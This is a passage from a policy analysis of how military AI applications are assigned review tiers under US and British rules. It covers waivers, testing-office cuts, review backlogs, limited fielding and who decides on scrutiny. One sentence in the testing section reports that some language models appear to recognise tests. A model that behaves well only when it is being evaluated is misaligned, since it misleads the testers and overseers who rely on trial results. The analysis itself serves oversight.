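- test it in a realistic context
- obtain an evaluation from a reviewer who had not helped to develop it, where practicable
- train its operators and guard against overreliance

The agency then had to monitor the AI and list it in an annual inventory. The agency was not supposed to use the AI if the benefits did not meaningfully outweigh the remaining risks. For AI outside the special categories, the framework only encouraged these practices.

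An agency's chief AI officer could waive one or more of the practices for a particular application, for up to a year at a time. The officer had to explain in writing why compliance would, for example, create an "unacceptable impediment to critical agency operations", and report the waiver to the department head and the president's national security adviser within three days. The Pentagon had to publish its total number of waivers each year. A waiver of the senior review under Directive 3000.09 has no end date. The 2024 waivers did, but they were renewable, and an official under pressure could call many delays an unacceptable impediment.

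A presidential memorandum rescinded the framework in June 2026. Four days later, the Electronic Privacy Information Center, an American civil liberties group, argued in *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) that the memorandum promised to respect rights but gave agencies little information on how to do so. The old framework had prohibited some uses, identified others for extra scrutiny and set minimum practices, and the memorandum contained no equivalent. Small Wars Journal's *Speed Over Caution* (2026) found that the memorandum kept the language of human accountability but removed several layers of pre-deployment review.

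In *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right—and Leaves Unresolved*, Nguyen and Horowitz are less critical. Horowitz sees more continuity than change in the policy because both memoranda make people responsible for how they use AI, but he doubts that everyone will trust this White House to carry out the policy. Nguyen expects the government to build its own ways to test AI.

EPIC's objection matters more for review tiers. A programme office may know that a commander will answer for a mistake but not know which tests to run. The loss could be temporary, because the White House also ordered a new governance policy within 90 days. It asked that the policy match the civilian rules where appropriate. Those rules, summarised in AGORA's *Accelerating Federal Use of AI through Innovation, Governance, and Public Trust* (2025), require risk management for high-impact AI.

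### Britain's JSP 936

Britain assigns tiers by rating the risk of each use. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Dependable Artificial Intelligence (AI) in Defence* (2024), known as JSP 936, covers AI from human resources software to weapons, but excludes ordinary search engines, predictive text and low-risk office tools. The ministry publishes no list of acceptable and unacceptable systems because it considers compliance to depend on how a system does its work rather than on what it does.

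Each project team must assess the likelihood and impact of the project's ethical risks, which include physical harm, discrimination and unreliable behaviour. The overall rating determines who has to approve the project.

| Ethical risk rating | Who approves |
|---|---|
| Critical or severe | The Second Permanent Under Secretary, one of the ministry's most senior civil servants, or exceptionally ministers |
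| Major | A defence-wide body, such as the committee that approves investments |
| Moderate or minor | The organisation running the project, such as the Army, which may delegate the decision |

A cheap project can therefore need approval from the top. This suits AI, since a targeting program may cost less than one aircraft and still affect every strike an air force makes. The ministry also gives special attention to AI used in "kinetic effects", meaning physical force, and in novel or contentious applications. Project teams must refer these uses to the ministry's AI policy unit if the ethical risk is serious enough that the department's leaders should be responsible for it. If a system already in use starts to do severe harm, its users must halt it safely until they can manage the risk.

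The weak point is that the approval level depends on residual risk, the risk that remains if every safeguard is in place and works as intended. Suppose a targeting tool would be rated severe if nobody checked its proposals, but moderate if analysts checked each one. If the project team promises those checks, it can keep the decision within its own organisation, and nobody higher up has to ask whether the analysts will have time to make them. The ministry could close this gap by using the risk before safeguards to decide who reviews a project, and the residual risk to decide whether to approve it.

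Outsiders cannot see how projects arrive at their ratings. According to AI Knowledge Tree's *Supporting Resources*, the second part of JSP 936, which contains the risk assessment toolkit, is not public. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes the ministry's implementation of responsible AI as "at a formative stage" and names a shortage of qualified people as the greatest challenge. It does not disclose how many projects received each rating, so it offers little evidence that the tiers send the right projects to higher-level review.

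A list of uses, like the American one, is more predictable than a rating because two offices can check their software against the same words. But a list also goes out of date faster. Members of the British ethics panel acknowledged that it is difficult to write even a list of AI's main risks that won't soon be outdated.

General-purpose models complicate both schemes. National Security Memorandum 25 (archived by The American Presidency Project) predicted that shared, multi-purpose AI might replace many single-purpose tools. A staff could use the same language model to summarise leave requests and to propose targets. Both schemes handle this by assigning a tier to each use rather than to the model, but someone then has to notice when a familiar model is put to a new use.

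### When deeper review is worth the delay

Review takes time, and troops go without the system while they wait. Deeper review pays when:

p × d × H > C

Here p is the chance that the system has a serious fault, d is the chance that the review finds it, H is the harm that fixing the fault would prevent, and C is the loss caused by the delay. H and C have to be in the same units.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that there is a 5 per cent chance of a serious fault, that a review would find it 60 per cent of the time, and that the fault would do 100 units of harm. The review would prevent an average of 0.05 × 0.6 × 100 = 3 units of harm, so it is worth doing if the delay causes 2 units. If the fault would do only 10 units of harm, the review would prevent an average of 0.3 units, which is less than the same delay causes.

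Officials who cannot estimate the chance of a fault can instead calculate the chance at which a review would break even. With 100 units of harm at stake, that is 2 ÷ (0.6 × 100), or about 3.3 per cent. They then only have to judge whether the true chance is higher, which is easier than estimating it exactly.

Anyone choosing between two tiers of review should count only the additional faults that the deeper one would find. If a system has a 5 per cent chance of a fault that would cause 100 units of harm, raising detection from 60 to 80 per cent would prevent an expected 0.05 × 0.2 × 100 = 1 unit of harm. That would not justify a further delay that does 2 units of harm. If the fault would cause 1,000 units, the deeper review would prevent an expected 10, and the longer wait would be worthwhile.

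This approach is familiar in defence. The UK Ministry of Defence's *JSP 815 Element 4 Risk assessments and safety cases* (2024) lets employers compare the size of a risk with the effort and expense of reducing it.

In war, delay can also lead to deaths. Suppose each unit in the example is one life and the system under review would protect a base from drones. The review prevents three deaths on average, but if four soldiers would die because of the delay, the review leads to more deaths than it prevents. Members of the British panel wanted the ministry to pay more attention to the ethical risks of not using AI, and such deaths are the best argument for doing so.

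Weighing the harm from delay against the harm from faults can mislead, though. A sponsor, the office or command that wants the system, may count the soldiers who died waiting for it more carefully than the civilians whom a fault would have killed. Even if the comparison favours speed, it cannot excuse a missing legal review, because a state may not use an unlawful weapon however much harm the delay causes.

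Tiers can also reduce delay without reducing testing. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (2025) attributes the slow adoption of many AI tools at the Pentagon to uncertainty in areas such as testing, assurance and requirements. If a programme's staff know its tier at the start, they can collect the right evidence the first time.

### Three applications placed in tiers

The placements below are illustrative and do not come from either government.

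| | Logistics forecaster | Target-recommendation tool | Armed swarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Severity and reversibility | Shortages that staff can usually correct | Deaths | Deaths |
| People exposed | Units that depend on the supplies | Anyone near a proposed target | Anyone in the search area |
| Time to intervene | Days | Minutes or seconds | Seconds, or none if jamming cuts the link |
| Novelty | Low | Moderate | High |
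| Test evidence | Years of supply records | Past cases, some with uncertain answers | Trials that cannot cover every interaction between drones |
| Tier | Low | High | Highest |

The forecaster predicts how many tyres, shells or bags of blood a brigade will need. Its developers can run it on last year's records and compare its forecasts with what units used. If it orders too few tyres, a supply officer can correct the order before lorries stand idle. JSP 936 covers AI in logistics planning, but this forecaster would probably rate as minor or moderate risk, and the Army could approve it.

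An AI supply forecaster would belong in a higher tier if it controlled the only supply of blood to a surrounded unit. It can also influence an attack indirectly. If it wrongly predicts a shortage of small bombs, planners may choose larger ones that kill more people nearby. The British panel warned that tools used well before a targeting decision can have "invisible" but significant influence on it. Reviewers should therefore ask who uses a forecast and for what.

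The target-recommendation tool belongs in a high tier even though a person approves every strike. Because people often defer to such recommendations, reviewers should test the software and its users together. Ordinary software rules do not ensure that they will. *Is US Defense Acquisition Ready to Acquire AI-Enabled Capabilities?* (2026) applied the Pentagon's software acquisition pathway to a hypothetical targeting AI. It found extensive guidance on responsible AI, but the pathway did not turn that guidance into mandatory planning documents or review gates for human oversight.

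One tier may be too crude for everything such a tool does. An article in The Cove proposes a matrix of five targeting phases, three tempos and three roles for the AI. A tool that supports slow, deliberate target development would then face different rules from one that recommends an urgent strike. This distinguishes cases sensibly, but it produces 45 combinations, and the article does not propose what rule should apply to each. A few broad tiers, with extra conditions for urgent strikes, would be easier to remember in a command post.

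The armed swarm needs the deepest review. One software fault could affect every drone at once, and operators could not correct dozens of attacks in a few seconds. If the swarm selects its own targets and attacks them with explosives, Directive 3000.09 already requires senior review. Even a swarm that attacks only targets an operator has chosen should stay in this tier until testers have seen how the drones behave when some of them lose contact.

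### Sponsors who understate the risk

A sponsor has good reason to prefer a low tier and can get one by making small changes to its estimates. In the invented example, review was worth 3 units. If the sponsor halves its estimates of both the chance of a fault and the harm, that value falls to 0.025 × 0.6 × 50 = 0.75 units, well below the loss from delay, though neither estimate would look absurd by itself.

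An office could also avoid closer review by how it describes a system's role. FedScoop's *OPM memo attempts to clear path for more AI use in federal hiring* (2026) reports that the Office of Personnel Management, the federal government's personnel agency, said AI that supports the evaluation of job applicants probably does not belong in the category needing more risk management. That may be right for some of these tools, but an office that wanted to avoid scrutiny of targeting software could similarly argue that the software merely supports the commander and is not the principal basis for a strike.

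Random checks would make it riskier for sponsors to underrate their applications. Reviewers could reassess one in ten low-tier applications from the beginning and compare the ratings. They could also look for low-rated applications that had caused incidents. A sponsor that repeatedly underestimated risk could lose the right to use the lowest tier for a year.

### Risk that rises with scale

JSP 936 allows a project to argue that AI is no riskier than the people or technology it replaces. That argument is fair if the amount of work stays the same. Suppose analysts propose 10 targets a day and 2 per cent are wrong, which is one wrong target every five days. Software with the same error rate that proposes 500 a day will produce ten wrong targets every day. The people who check the targets will also have less time for each.

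The dispute over Lavender, an Israeli system used in Gaza, shows how much the number of targets and the error rate matter. The Israeli magazine +972 reported in 2024 that Israeli forces had relied heavily on AI-derived target lists. The Israeli military said that Lavender was a database for cross-referencing intelligence and called the magazine's figures "baseless in fact". The Cove argues that such a tool needs a clear procedure whether a list held 37,000 targets or 3,700, and whether 10 per cent or 1 per cent were wrong. The larger figures imply 3,700 errors and the smaller ones 37, and a procedure that could catch 37 errors might be overwhelmed by 3,700.

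An approval should state how many people may use a tool and how many outputs they may act on each day. A trial with one brigade could start in a middle tier of review, and wider use would require a higher one. The daily limit would be easy to enforce because the software can count its own outputs.

### Uses that fit no tier

New uses cause different problems in each scheme. With a list of uses, an office may treat anything missing from the list as low-risk. The 2024 American framework guarded against this with its general definition, but an agency still had to recognise that a new use met it. With ratings, the office has to estimate a likelihood for something nobody has tried. Under JSP 936, particularly novel uses can go to ministers, though novelty alone is a poor guide because a completely new use, such as a new way to plan canteen menus, can carry little risk.

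One answer is to put any use that nobody has assigned to a tier into the higher one by default. This gives sponsors a reason to seek a decision quickly, and it keeps dangerous applications from escaping review merely because the rules do not mention them. But harmless applications would fill the queue, and sponsors might describe new software as a version of existing software to avoid the default.

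Whether the default prevents more harm than it causes depends on how many uses are dangerous and how much harm each could do. Using the earlier invented numbers, suppose there are 100 such uses, of which 10 are dangerous and put 100 units of harm at stake each, and 90 are minor and put 10 units at stake each. A full review of every use would cause 200 units of harm through delay and prevent only 57. The default would prevent as much harm as it caused only if about 63 per cent of the uses were dangerous. If each dangerous use put 1,000 units at stake, that threshold would fall to about 6 per cent.

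Quickly screening every use would usually be better than fully reviewing every use. If screening took 0.05 units per use and identified the 10 dangerous uses, screening everything and reviewing those 10 would take 25 units and prevent 30 units of harm. This approach would still break even if screening missed half of the dangerous uses.

The higher tier is therefore a good default for uses that could kill people or do irreversible damage, provided that a screening can move them down within days. Other new uses could begin on a small scale while they await screening. If the screeners miss their deadline, a potentially lethal use should stay in the higher tier. Otherwise, a sponsor could get it approved by sending the screeners more cases than they can read.

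## Whether a faster review can still find problems

Reviewers spend only part of a review looking for faults. They spend the rest waiting for a test range, rewriting documents and collecting signatures. The Pentagon can cut the waiting and paperwork without missing more faults, but it can't cut the trials or the analysis without missing more.

### What the Pentagon can shorten

Suppose the review of a loitering munition takes 26 weeks, divided as follows. The numbers are invented.

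| Stage | Weeks now | Weeks after changes | What changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waiting for a test range | 4 | 0 | The programme books the range during development |
| Trials | 8 | 8 | Nothing |
| Independent analysis of the results | 4 | 4 | Nothing |
| Legal review | 3 | 1 | Lawyers do two weeks of the work during the trials |
| Rewriting the evidence for different offices | 3 | 1 | Every office accepts the same file |
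| Decisions by three officials | 4 | 2 | The officials read the file at the same time |
| Total | 26 | 16 | |

These changes save ten weeks without removing any trials. Suppose the eight weeks of trials consist of 300 flights. If the Pentagon instead cut them to 75 flights in two weeks, it would save only six weeks, and testers would be much less likely to find a rare fault. A fault that occurs in one flight in a hundred has a 95 per cent chance of appearing at least once in 300 flights, but only a 53 per cent chance in 75.

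A second team analysing the same weapon may notice what the first team missed if it interprets the test results for itself rather than copying them onto another form. If each team has a 60 per cent chance of finding a serious fault and they work separately, the chance that both miss it is 0.4 × 0.4, or 16 per cent, compared with 40 per cent for one team. The second team adds less if both rely on the same assumption, such as a manufacturer's claim about how a sensor performs in rain.

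Lawyers can study the munition's intended targets and planned use while testers are still flying it. But to decide whether troops can direct it at military objectives, they need trial results showing how often it hits something else.

### The record of senior reviews

Nobody outside the Pentagon can tell how long each part of a real senior review takes. In 2019 the department said that no weapon had yet been required to undergo one. Breaking Defense's *DoD's clarified AI policy flashes 'green light' for robotic weapons* pointed out that either no proposed weapon had the features that trigger the review, or any weapon that did had received a waiver.

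The Pentagon became less open after it revised the directive in January 2023. That month, an official told campaign groups that he could not comment "on individual weapons systems", according to Human Rights Watch. In August 2023, a senior Pentagon expert on AI and autonomy told DefenseScoop that the department had started the review process, but suggested that the details were classified. The expert's statement is the best public evidence that officials have reviewed anything, but it does not show which weapon they reviewed or what they decided.

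Little more has become public since. In March 2026 the Congressional Research Service noted that senior officials had not publicly confirmed whether the United States had lethal autonomous weapons or was developing them. A month later, the Service's *Pentagon-Anthropic Dispute over Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) added that the Pentagon was not publicly known to use any frontier AI model inside an autonomous weapon.

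*Reports on approval and deployment of lethal autonomous weapon systems*, part of the US defence law for the 2025 fiscal year, requires the Pentagon to send Congress's defence committees four lists of lethal autonomous weapons every year until 2029: those that senior officials have approved, those that received a waiver, those still under review and those that officials did not approve. The first report was due by 31 December 2025. The report must be unclassified, with a classified annex if necessary, but the law does not require anyone to publish it, and no public copy is known.

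In the following year's law, U.S. Congress' *Notification of waivers under Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* added legal reviews to the lists. It also required the Pentagon to tell the committees about each waiver within 30 days, including the reason for it and how long it should last.

Without these figures, nobody can show that the senior review is too slow or too lax. Suppose the Pentagon revealed that it had reviewed ten weapons in an average of nine months and approved them all. Testers might have spent most of the nine months flying the weapons, so the average wouldn't show that the review itself was slow. Programme offices might also have dropped their worst designs before applying, in which case even a strict review could have approved all ten.

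The lists that Congress ordered would not show whether faster reviews still find problems either. They must give the date of each approval but need not give the date of the application, so a reader could not work out how long a review took. They must also name the weapons that officials did not approve, but need not describe the faults that reviewers found. To judge speed, Congress would need to know when each application arrived, when the evidence was complete and when officials decided. It would also need to compare the faults that reviewers found with those that troops discovered later to judge how thorough the reviews were.

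The Pentagon could also estimate how much its reviewers miss by having two teams examine the same system separately. Suppose one team finds 12 faults in a targeting program, the other finds 10, and 6 are on both lists. The first team found 6 of the second team's 10, so it probably finds about 60 per cent of all faults. That puts the total at about 12 ÷ 0.6 = 20. Together the teams found 16, so about 4 remain undetected. The true number could be higher, because some faults are hard for any team to find.

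Human Rights Watch wants the reviews to be transparent so that outsiders can monitor them. The Pentagon has good reason to keep a weapon's weaknesses secret, since an enemy could exploit them. But that does not justify hiding how many reviews it conducts, how long they take on average or how often reviewers send a weapon back for more work, because an enemy could do very little with those numbers.

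### The pressure for speed

Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered an "AI-first" force in a January 2026 strategy memorandum from the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's preferred name for the Department of Defense. He wrote that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". This may well be true of software that forecasts demand for tyres, but it is not necessarily true of an armed swarm.

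The memorandum lists test and evaluation among the possible "blockers" to rapid experimentation and fielding. It creates a Barrier Removal Board that meets monthly and can waive requirements not set by statute. Air University's *War Department SWAT Team Removes Barriers to Efficient AI Development* quotes Hegseth as saying that the department now treats barriers in testing and other areas as "operational risks, not simply bureaucratic inconveniences".

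The senior review is required by Pentagon policy, not statute, so the board's waiver power could on its face extend to it. But Directive 3000.09 reserves the power to waive that review for the Deputy Secretary, and the memorandum does not specify which rule prevails. The board belongs to the Under Secretary for Research and Engineering, so the official responsible for removing obstacles is also one of the three who must approve an autonomous weapon before development.

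Hegseth also wants troops to have the latest AI models within 30 days of their public release. Testers who cannot get a model early would have to finish in the same 30 days that engineers need to install it. That may be enough time to run thousands of automated test questions, but not to see how targeting staff behave after weeks of relying on the model's advice.

The counter-drone guidance of autumn 2026 is more specific about which steps it changes. Vincent reports that the September version orders a single, department-wide process for granting an "authority to operate", the permission that software needs to run on military networks. The process aims to cut the wait from months to days or weeks for systems that have already passed testing. A task force will also keep shared hazard assessments and approved safety measures, so that safety offices at different bases don't each have to start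 from nothing when they review the same jammer.

These savings are sensible if the earlier evidence still applies. A hazard assessment for a jammer at a desert base may not hold at a base beside a civilian airport, so reviewers at the second base would still need to check what is different there.

Under a corrected version from November, completed legal reviews go to the Pentagon's general counsel through the task force's own legal adviser. The corrected version also drops a sentence about a deputy general counsel helping to coordinate a "fielding review". This change seems to concern who coordinates the fielding review, and Vincent does not report that Hegseth abolished that review.

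Hegseth also instructed officials to record any delay or denial of a counter-drone request as a "risk of inaction" and report it to the task force. These records could show where requests get stuck. But a reviewer who refuses a dangerous jammer will have to explain the entry, and Vincent mentions no similar record for approving one. The Pentagon could make this fairer by also recording approvals that led to accidents and by counting days spent waiting separately from days spent testing.

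The software guidance of September 2026 adds checks for AI-written code. *Pentagon sets procedures for AI-assisted software development* (Harper, 2026) describes an instruction that treats such code as "unverified input" and requires the same types of review and security testing as for human-written code. A person must approve any AI-generated change to functions that are critical for safety or security. Pentagon components must also check that a system meets its performance benchmarks before deployment and keep monitoring it in operation.

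| Measure | Approval steps removed or merged | Checks that remain |
|---|---|---|
| AI strategy, January 2026 | None by name, but a board can waive non-statutory requirements | Those in statute, and any others the board leaves alone |
| Counter-drone guidance, September and November 2026 | Network permissions merge into one process, and legal reviews take a new route | Safety and legal reviews, and testing before the faster network permission |
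| Software instruction, September 2026 | None reported | Code review, security testing, human approval of critical AI-generated changes, and monitoring |

The software instruction may still put reviewers under more pressure. If AI lets a team write five times as much code, the people who must approve the critical changes will have far more to read. Unless the Pentagon adds reviewers, the current ones will have to take longer or look at each change less carefully.

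### The capacity to test

The Pentagon has cut back the office that oversees its most realistic tests. Congress created the office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, in 1983 after scandals over weapons that had not been properly tested. For the weapons the office oversees, the director can reject a weak test plan or order new tests after an update.

In May 2025 Hegseth ordered the Pentagon's testing office to shrink to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior leader. According to Military Times' *Hegseth directs reorg of Pentagon testing office, appoints new leader* (2025), he said an internal review had found "redundant, non-essential, non-statutory functions" that slowed the delivery of the best systems to troops. He expected to save about $300 million a year. Members of Congress put the budget cut at almost 80 per cent in a letter to Hegseth published by Senator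 Warren's office (2026). Much of the money had paid for outside analysts, and Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD's Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of 'Honest Broker'* reported that 100 to 200 contract staff would go.

The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, examined the results a year later. GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026) lists the office's authorised civilian positions by area.

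| Area | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Front office | 17 | 7 | 7 |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 |
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 |
| Unassigned | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Total | 89 | 30 | 45 |

The earlier total is uncertain. According to Breaking Defense's *Recent DoD changes risk fielding weapons with hidden problems, watchdog warns* (2026), the office had 126 civilian positions before the cuts, of which 106 were filled. Both counts fell to 30 in June 2025. The office had grown to 45 by January, so citing only the 30 understates its size at that point. Cyber assessment had almost recovered by then, but land warfare still had only about a quarter of its earlier positions.

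The number of programmes the office oversees also fell, from 265 in 2024 to 173 in 2025. Some left the list because the Pentagon had cancelled or merged them, and others because officials decided they no longer needed oversight. Each civilian position still had more programmes to cover, with nearly six in June 2025 compared with two or three before the cuts, depending on which staff count is right. If the list stayed at 173, each position had just under four in January 2026.

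GAO found that the changes had streamlined some processes, which gives the official case some support. But it also found that the remaining staff had taken on more work than they could handle and lacked the expertise to oversee some programmes. The gap in electronic warfare expertise is serious for autonomous weapons because jamming is often the reason to let a weapon attack without an operator.

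Losing contractors caused a different problem. The Institute for Defense Analyses, a non-profit research organisation, had managed the Pentagon's raw test data. According to the letter from Senator Warren's office, staff at the testing office had trouble overseeing programmes for about two months because they could not access the data. As of May 2026, the Pentagon had not given GAO any analysis to justify the cuts.

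None of this proves that the cuts have let a dangerous weapon reach troops. GAO's warning about "undocumented" shortfalls comes from the office's own staff, who know the work well but have an interest in keeping it. Outsiders are now less able to check, because by the end of July 2026 the Pentagon had removed the office's unclassified annual reports from its website.

The cuts to the testing office may not even make reviews faster. The military services run most of the trials, and the office examines their plans and results. If the services must wait for an overloaded official to approve a test plan, the cuts lengthen the review without adding time to look for faults.

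### When applications outrun reviewers

The number of applications under review at any time equals the number that arrive each year multiplied by the time each one takes, in years. Suppose an office receives 40 applications a year and spends six months on each:

40 × 0.5 = 20 applications under review

Suppose a wider definition of autonomous weapons brings in 80 applications a year, and the office can finish only 50. The backlog grows by 30 a year. If it starts with 20 applications waiting or under review, it will reach 80 after two years. A new application will then take about 80 ÷ 50 = 1.6 years to get a decision, even though no reviewer has slowed down.

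The office could rush its reviews. Suppose 5 per cent of applications have a serious fault, and a full review finds 60 per cent of those faults while a rushed one finds 40 per cent.

| | Full reviews | Rushed reviews |
|---|---|---|
| Applications finished in a year | 50 | 80 |
| Serious faults among them | 2.5 | 4 |
| Faults found | 1.5 | 1.6 |
| Faults missed | 1 | 2.4 |
| Applications added to the backlog | 30 | 0 |

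Rushing reviews clears the queue and finds about as many faults, but it lets more than twice as many faults through. A performance report that counted only finished reviews and faults found would make rushing look like an improvement.

A better response is to send fewer applications to full review. If a quick screening moved 35 of the 80 to a lighter tier, 45 would remain and the backlog would shrink by 5 a year. The Pentagon could also hire more reviewers, and it may need to, since a Senate committee has backed a broader framework for military AI (Liang, 2026, *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*). Anyone who proposes a wider definition should estimate how many more applications it will bring and who will review them.

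### Parallel review, continuous testing and shared ranges

Letting lawyers, testers and senior officials work at the same time shortens each case but does not reduce the work involved. It therefore helps when reviewers are waiting for one another to finish, but does little for an office that already has more work than it can finish. It can also waste effort. If lawyers object to one of the munition's target types halfway through the trials, testers may have spent weeks on attacks that the Army will never authorise. The preliminary legal review that Directive 3000.09 already requires should identify many of these objections early.

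Continuous testing can save more time because testers find faults while engineers can still fix them cheaply. An independent tester who joins during development might notice that a camera fails in fog before the contractor has built a hundred of them. The GAO reported in December 2025 that policies for the two acquisition pathways that account for most weapons spending largely left out practices such as involving testers early. By August 2026, the Pentagon had carried out none of the audit's 13 recommendations, according to the letter to Hegseth.

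If engineers see the same decoys in every monthly test, they may train the munition to pass by ignoring those decoys and no others. People outside the programme should choose some of the trials, and testers should keep those secret until the end. Some language models also show signs of recognising tests, so good behaviour in a trial before use is weaker evidence of how they will behave afterwards.

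Shared test ranges would spare each programme from building its own and could make results easier to compare. A common range with jamming equipment, civilian vehicles and decoys could run several weapons through the same conditions in a week. But a flaw in the range would affect the testing of every weapon that used it. If all its civilian lorries were white, a whole generation of munitions might pass without anyone learning how they respond to green ones. The range's managers would have to keep changing the conditions, using recent reports from the front.

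Shared data has a similar weakness. Testing staff could not reach their data for two months, which was possible because one contractor held so much of it. GAO suggested considering a Pentagon repository instead.

### Limited fielding with monitoring

Reviewers can also approve a system for a few units, a few months and certain uses, then watch how it performs before allowing wider use. Hegseth's January memorandum favours a similar approach, calling for "continuous field experimentation" with feedback from troops within days and frequent updates. It requires measures of speed, use and effect on missions, but does not specifically require counts of errors or harm to civilians.

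A small trial limits the harm a fault can do. If a munition hits the wrong target in 1 per cent of attacks, 50 attacks will produce an average of 0.5 mistakes, while 5,000 will produce 50. But a small trial is also less likely to reveal the fault. Fifty attacks have only about a 39 per cent chance of including even one such mistake. If troops can check the results of only half the attacks, the chance that they discover one falls to about 22 per cent. A trial without reported accidents is therefore weak evidence that the munition is safe.

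Limited fielding works best when people can see the system's errors. A jammer that protects a base is a good candidate because its operators can recover the drones it brings down and quickly hear about any effect on nearby aircraft. A munition that attacks behind enemy lines is a poor candidate because its errors are harder to see. For targeting software, the safest approach is to let the program propose targets but not show them to commanders. Analysts can then compare its proposals with their own, and its mistakes cannot lead to an attack.

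An autonomous weapon would still need the second senior approval even if its fielding were limited. But officials could approve the weapon with a limit on the number of attacks and require another decision before raising that limit.

The same approach could weaken testing if offices used the label "trial" for convenience. The letter to Hegseth quotes GAO's concern that the military services may be using rapid prototyping and the "middle tier" acquisition pathway, a faster route for buying equipment, to avoid operational testing. In February 2026 the testing office oversaw only 15 of roughly 110 middle-tier programmes. Some of the others may carry little risk, but an office that expected its weapon to do badly would have an obvious reason to choose a fast route with so little outside oversight.

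A limited approval should therefore state in advance which results would end the trial. For the base's jammer, the rule might be to switch it off after any interference with a civilian aircraft. Someone outside the programme should have the authority to enforce that rule, because the unit using the jammer may have come to depend on it. The approval should also expire on a fixed date unless officials renew it. Otherwise a temporary system could stay in service for years because nobody had decided to withdraw it.

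## Who decides that an application needs different scrutiny

A faster review helps only the applications that reach reviewers. Suppose intelligence analysts use a language model to summarise reports, and an officer then asks it to list buildings worth bombing. Although the software has not changed, somebody has to recognise that the use is new, and somebody has to decide which review it needs. In an emergency, somebody may also have to decide whether the use can go ahead without review.

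Noticing that an application is new, assigning it to a review, and excusing it from one are separate powers. Noticing requires close knowledge of the software and its users, and a false alarm takes up only a little of a reviewer's time. Whoever excuses an application needs authority and a willingness to answer for the result, because a mistake could kill people whom a review would have saved.

Under Directive 3000.09, the programme office largely decides whether its weapon needs different scrutiny and which review it gets. The office determines whether the weapon is autonomous and whether an exemption applies, and it can ask the Pentagon's working group for advice. Only the Deputy Secretary of Defense can formally waive the senior review, but an office that wrongly classifies its weapon as exempt avoids that review without a waiver. Strict control of waivers therefore achieves little unless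 someone outside the programme can challenge the classification.

### The candidates inside the Pentagon and outside it

| Candidate | Knowledge | Independence | Speed | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programme's sponsor | Best on the design | Poor | Immediate | Mostly for cost and schedule |
| Commander | Best on how troops use the system | Poor | Immediate | For attacks, mostly afterwards |
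| Legal advisers | Good on the law and planned targets | Moderate | Hours to weeks | For their advice, but others decide |
| Independent testers | Best on faults in realistic conditions | Good while their funding is secure | Weeks to months | To the defence secretary and Congress |
| Standing panel | Broad, but thin on any one system | Depends on the members | Days, if it meets often | Weak, because members share the blame |
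| Senior officials | Mostly what others send them | Moderate | Days to weeks | Strong if someone records their reasons |
| Legislature | Limited and late | Good | Months to years | To voters |
| Company that makes the model | Best on the model, poor on secret uses | Independent of the Pentagon, but not of its own sales | Immediate | To its owners and under its contracts |

The sponsor and the commander will usually see a new use first. But both want the system, so neither should make the final decision on whether it needs a review. Under a good rule, they would have to report new uses, and someone else would assign the review.

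Military lawyers often learn of a new use of AI early because commanders ask them about planned attacks. A lawyer who hears that staff have begun taking targets from a language model could ask for a review the same day. But lawyers can only advise commanders, and they need testers to tell them how often the model is wrong.

Independent testers are the best judges of what a review should examine, but they are less likely to notice a new use of software that has already left testing. Their office has also lost staff, and Liang reports that the Pentagon's 2027 budget request would cut its funding by two-thirds. Testers can still refuse to call a weapon effective even if they depend on the department's leaders for money, but they cannot examine programmes without staff.

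A standing panel is best at assigning reviews because it can compare cases. If it sees the files for both a set of drones and the software that directs them, it can recognise the two as one weapon. The directive's working group could do this, but only if it could call in cases itself rather than wait for a service to ask. Congress has also created a possible alternative, the Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee, which LawAI, a legal research organisation, lists among the notable provisions of the 2026 defence act. Judging by its name, however, the committee may focus on future developments and have little time to classify individual drones.

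Senior officials, not panels, should have the power to grant waivers, because a named official cannot shift the blame to others. If an eight-member panel votes to waive approval for a munition that then hits a hospital, each member can blame the other seven. The directive already gives this power to one senior official, the Deputy Secretary. Oddly, this means that three officials must agree to approve an autonomous weapon, but one can decide that it needs no approval. The Deputy Secretary outranks the under secretaries, but higher rank does not make an official better able to judge whether a weapon can distinguish a launcher from a truck.

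### What Congress already requires

Congress requires the Pentagon to report on those who review individual weapons, but does not itself review the weapons. Section 1066 of the 2025 National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual law that sets defence policy, requires yearly lists of lethal autonomous weapons, and section 1061 of the 2026 act requires a 30-day notice of each waiver.

AGORA's text of the *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2026, Section 1061* requires notice of waivers under Directive 3000.09 "or any successor directive", so the Pentagon cannot end the notices merely by replacing the directive. It could still reduce them by writing a new directive that requires senior review for fewer weapons, because fewer weapons would then need a waiver.

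The duty to give notice also has limits. It applies only after the Deputy Secretary has granted a waiver, so troops could use a weapon for weeks before Congress learned of the waiver. The notice must give the waiver's expected duration, but that estimate does not bind the Pentagon. The law also does not require notice when a programme office informally excuses a weapon from review, either by claiming an exemption or by deciding that an update is too small for another review.

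A legislature can withhold money until it receives the reports it has required. The U.S. Senate's *Senate Bill 4784* (2026), the committee version of the 2027 NDAA, would limit the Defense Autonomous Warfare Group, a Pentagon drone organisation, to 80 per cent of its 2027 funds until Congress received two reports required by earlier laws. Until then, the defence secretary's office could spend no more than 95 per cent of its travel money. Congress could attach the same condition to the lists of autonomous weapons, giving officials who want to travel a personal reason to make sure the lists arrived.

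### The 2027 defence bill: the Senate committee's text

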